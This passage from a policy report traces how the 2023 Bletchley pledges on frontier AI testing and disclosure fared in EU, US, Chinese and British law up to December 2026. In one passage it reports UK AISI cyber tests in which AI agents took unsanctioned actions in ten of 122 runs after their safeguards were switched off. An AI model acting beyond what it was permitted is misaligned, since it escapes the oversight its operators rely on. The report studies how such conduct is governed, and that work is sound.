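This fixed two weaknesses in the Declaration's sentence on transparency. It set a deadline for companies to publish their frameworks, so anyone could check whether they had, and several missed it. It also specified who would receive the information. The public would get a general account, and "trusted actors" such as the company's home government could get details too sensitive to publish. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise it for setting them too high.

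The companies promised much less on testing. They agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain how governments were involved, if at all. A company could therefore meet the commitments without giving any government access to its models, as long as it disclosed this.

### Disclosure in European and American law

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. That is a tenth of the general threshold in Biden's executive order. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

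The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs the code gives the Commission's AI Office its safety framework. It also supplies a report on each model's risks and evaluations by the time it puts the model on the market, or shortly afterwards in some cases. British officials had suggested much the same items in October 2023 as a "potential menu".

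Signing is optional, but a developer that refuses must show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Most of this information goes to officials, but California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, makes more of it public. A large developer must publish its safety framework. It must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment before or when it releases a new frontier model. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

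SB 53 also requires the company to follow the framework it has published. The state's attorney general can therefore sue over a broken promise that would have damaged only the company's reputation under the Seoul commitments. But California does not approve frameworks or set the thresholds in them, so a company that writes a vague framework has few specific commitments it could violate.

New York's RAISE Act was stronger at first. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's.

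| | EU AI Act and code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models or developers covered | Models above 10²⁵ training operations | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million | Broadly as in California |
| Main recipient | The Commission's AI Office | The public; incident reports go to the state's emergency services office | The public; incident reports go to a new office in the state's financial regulator |
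| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A developer with annual worldwide sales of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million in Europe, but less than €1.2 million for a single violation in California. The American laws are also less secure, because in December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

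These laws go well beyond what the governments encouraged in the Declaration, because they cover results and incidents as well as plans. But the developer still writes the reports, so an official who doubts a company's account of its tests needs access to the model to check it.

### Where must a developer let others test a model?

Narayan told MPs on 8 July 2026 that he knew of no country, certainly outside the United States, where a statute gave the government access to models before release (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He overlooked China, and less than four weeks later the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models itself.

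China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, eleven weeks before the Bletchley summit. A company that wants to offer the public a service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, the regulator's local offices also test the model with questions before they accept the filing. China therefore already had a compulsory state check before launch when Britain kept it out of the testing session.

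The check has a different purpose, though. A Chinese technical standard of February 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and breaches of other people's rights. The standard requires a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list and no more than 5% of those on an acceptable list. The second limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

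A model could meet these targets and still be able to plan a cyber attack or help a novice grow a virus, because the standard does not require the company to measure either ability. The rules also apply only to services for the public in China, so a company does not need approval to use a powerful model internally.

**The European Union.** Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model if it cannot tell from a developer's documents whether the developer is complying with the AI Act, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of scientists. It may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface or to its source code. It can fine a developer that refuses. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict,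 withdraw or recall the model.

AISI has none of these powers. The Commission can investigate a model, but the Act does not require developers to submit each new model and wait for a decision, so the Commission would normally examine a model that customers were already using.

The code of practice comes closer to what the participants in the 2023 session had in mind. Its signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators assess a model's systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They may skip the independent assessment if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The developer picks the evaluators, who need not work for a government. With those exceptions, the commitment matches the external evaluation in the testing statement, and a regulator uses the code to judge compliance.

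No US federal statute requires a developer to let anyone test a model before release. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test for catastrophic abilities before release and to hire outside auditors from 2026, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The state's SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators, but does not require it to use any.

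Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. An auditor mainly checks whether a company kept its commitments. If a company's framework promises a biological test before every launch, the auditor asks for records of that test, whereas an evaluator would run it. Audits should catch a developer that skips its own tests, but they may miss one whose tests are too easy.

Legislators who want a real testing duty would also have to define what the testers receive. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran AI agents on cyber tasks 122 times and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. The same models could not have taken most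 of these actions in a plain chat window. As eWeek points out, a law would therefore need to specify whether it covers only the base model or also an agent with tools, passwords and permission to act.

### Britain's promise of a law

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". According to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), it repeated the commitment that July in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation.

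The new government was still committed to legislating in January 2025, when it responded to the Commons science committee's report on AI. It agreed that Britain needed a law specific to AI and said it would publish a consultation "shortly". It also planned to establish AISI in law through an Act of Parliament, according to *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) by SCL, a British association for technology lawyers. But ministers described the purpose as strengthening AISI's voluntary collaboration with developers. A statute limited to that purpose would have made AISI harder to abolish but would not have given it a right of access to models.

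In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers were delaying the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June it reported that they would wait at least another year for a broader bill that also covered copyright. Rough found in October 2026 that the government had still not introduced the promised legislation. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given the government powers to make regulations on AI, chiefly about illegal AI-generated content, but it had not used them.

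In February 2026 Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, asked Narayan which British regulators could block an AI system before deployment. He could name only the conditions on automated decision-making in a 2025 data law (transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He said that in most areas regulators check compliance after release, while AISI assesses models beforehand. Chakrabarti compared AI with medicines, which need approval in advance, but Narayan thought it was more like the internet.

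AISI cannot stop a release, and the regulators that do have powers mostly act once people are using the product, which leaves a gap in oversight before release.

Narayan defended the voluntary system before the Business and Trade Committee in July. He said Britain was the only country outside the United States that could evaluate closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. None of the three trained its models in Britain, he said, and they cooperated because AISI was good at its work. He asked why the government should replace a method that had given it access with one that had not worked anywhere else. He did not rule out a statute "at some point".

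This argument is serious because AISI built its testing record without any legal power, and a clumsy law could lead developers who value the partnership to do only what the law requires. But in the same session Narayan called Britain's ability to examine the models "very tenuous". The Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard objected that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5, and had produced only interim results on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because its testing window was so short. Narayan replied that AISI's evaluations had been fairly full and offered to send MPs the details. He agreed with Maynard that Britain could not stop the models being released, and added that it could not stop capable Chinese models either, so the country had to prepare for them.

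Less than two months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. A law might not have changed that, given the pressure from Washington, but the release weakened the claim that AISI's good work was enough to secure access.

### Narayan on superintelligence and factory inspectors

Pressure for a law grew in September 2026, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) includes testing by regulators before a product reaches the market in its discussion of problems with existing protections.

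At the Labour conference soon afterwards, Narayan said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far exceed human abilities, because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. He therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

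John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban. The larger problem is that such copyright law does little about models trained abroad, which are the ones Britain uses. The picture agency Getty Images dropped the training claim from its London lawsuit against Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

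Narayan sounded more open to legislation on 12 October, when he said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026). He compared AISI with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He said Parliament's earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them.

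The comparison supports his view that a law needs experts behind it. It also supports his critics, because the Factory Act of 1833 gave the inspectors a legal right to enter the mills, while AISI's staff have to ask for permission.

### What the Commons business committee asked for

Liam Byrne's committee, by then called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic on 13 October. It then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, followed by AISI and senior officials. The committee announced a long-term inquiry the next day in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026).

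At the hearing, Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said his company could pause the training or deployment of a model, or decide not to release it, after a warning from AISI or the intelligence agencies. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if one of those bodies presented convincing evidence of danger. Both added that other companies may run the models on their own infrastructure, where the developer cannot always switch them off. The Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* also reports this limit.

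These statements were clearer than anything the companies wrote in 2023, but they still let each company judge whether the evidence was convincing. AISI can only produce evidence about models it has been able to test.

The committee published its report on 18 November. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs identify ten gaps in British safeguards:

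1. definitions of unacceptable harm and thresholds for risk
2. statutory powers of access to models
3. independent verification of developers' safety claims
4. controls on training, containment and the internal use of unreleased models
5. safety evidence before release
6. compulsory incident reporting
7. powers to restrict or halt deployment
8. safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models
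9. liability and redress
10. protection for whistleblowers

The testing statement had left the second, fifth and seventh gaps open three years earlier: how testers get access to a model, what a developer must show before launch, and who can block a release. The fourth goes further than anything the 2023 participants agreed to, because it covers models that a company uses internally and may never release.

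The MPs want an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to SCL. The bill would create a regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks, pause risky training, delay or ban deployment, and suspend services. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give evaluators meaningful access, and a major change to a model would trigger a new assessment.

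Separating the testers from the regulator makes sense because developers may tell AISI more if it cannot fine them. British air accident investigators are likewise independent of the aviation regulator, partly so that pilots and airlines will speak to them frankly. The separation would be hard to maintain, however, because under the committee's plan AISI's findings would inform the rules that the regulator enforces, so a company with something to hide would still have a reason to withhold it. Britain would also need two sets of experts in a field where it already competes with developers for staff.

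The committee acknowledges a more basic difficulty with the proposal, which is that a British regulator could not pause a training run in California or China. The MPs say that no single approach is enough, and they want an international convention as well as domestic law.

### The government's position in December 2026

Ministers normally reply to a committee's report within two months, which would be by mid-January 2027. They have so far neither accepted nor rejected a bill on frontier AI.

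Burnham's statement to MPs on 30 November, two weeks after the report, suggests that legislation on developers is not imminent. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* names only one bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an AI agent attacked a hospital, the hospital would have to tell the authorities, but the company that built the agent would have no such duty as its developer. Narayan said in October that the government would explore strengthening parts of the bill, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*.

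Burnham only "asked" AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI. The Budget backed the existing approach with another £500 million for AI-powered cyber defences, frontier AI testing and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. AISI's annual budget was already about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Britain still has no law requiring companies to give AISI their models for testing.

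### The proposals of autumn 2026

Finland led the most direct attempt to make testing compulsory. Its "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" asks for AI to remain under human control and for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. More than 20 countries had backed it by late September, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. Two of the ten countries in the Bletchley testing session, Germany and Canada, therefore now support a legal duty, after earlier acknowledging a principle. The United States and China have not signed.

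Britain had not signed the Finnish text by late September either, and Downing Street's announcement of 1 December does not mention it. Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, thought the government was holding back partly because AISI's special access to American models gave it a reason to align with Washington. He urged Burnham to sign anyway and then negotiate an agreement with the United States on how to apply the call. His explanation is plausible, but news of the White House's withholding request broke within days of his remarks, so aligning with Washington had not secured that access.

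The developers made their own offer. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he committed the company to having outside experts, known as embedded evaluators, work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could see models months before launch, including models the company never releases. But the company can ask them to leave, and the scheme's value depends on who chooses the evaluators and whether they may publish what they find.

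IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that in a second essay in November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including risk assessments, testing, audits and independent evaluators. His company, a leading developer, was by then asking for some duties that British ministers had not yet drafted.

Trump preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord under which each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. As under the Illinois law, an auditor hired by the company would check the company's own procedures, but the state would have no role.

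Burnham's plan is the Manchester Compact, which he hopes the G20 will sign at its summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. He has proposed four "guardrails":

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

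The second is firmer than the Declaration's sentence on transparency because it covers known risks and incidents as well as plans. Unlike the testing statement, the third does not say that the experts would examine the model itself, or do so before release. Burnham may add both requirements in the negotiations. AISI is due to publish proposals for international technical standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

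The choice between the Finnish call and the compact is much the same as the one Britain faced in 2023. The Finnish call is precise, but the two countries that build most frontier models have not joined it. The G20 includes both, but a text they could both sign would probably be vaguer. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The business committee has asked ministers to publish their aims for the G20 presidency within three months, including cooperation on model access and safety assessments. It also warned them not to delay safeguards at home while they negotiate.

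### The promises of 2023 in law

| Promise or undertaking in 2023 | Where it is law in early December 2026 | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are open about their plans for dangerous capabilities (the Declaration) | The EU, mainly towards officials; California, towards the public; New York from 1 January 2027 | The European Commission; the attorneys general of California and New York |
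| Private developers become more transparent in general (the Declaration) | Incident reporting in the EU and California, and in New York from 1 January 2027 | As above |
| Developers test their own models for safety (both texts) | The EU, for systemic risks; China, mainly for content | The European Commission; the Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Outsiders evaluate models before and after release (the testing statement) | No general duty to test for dangerous capabilities before release. The EU can evaluate models, China checks public services before launch, and Illinois will require audits from 2028 | The European Commission; the Cyberspace Administration of China; Illinois authorities |
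| Governments plan to share test results with countries where a model will be deployed (the testing statement) | Nowhere as a general duty | Nobody |
| Companies give AISI access before release (British ministers' account) | Nowhere; Britain has not introduced the bill it promised in 2024 | Nobody |
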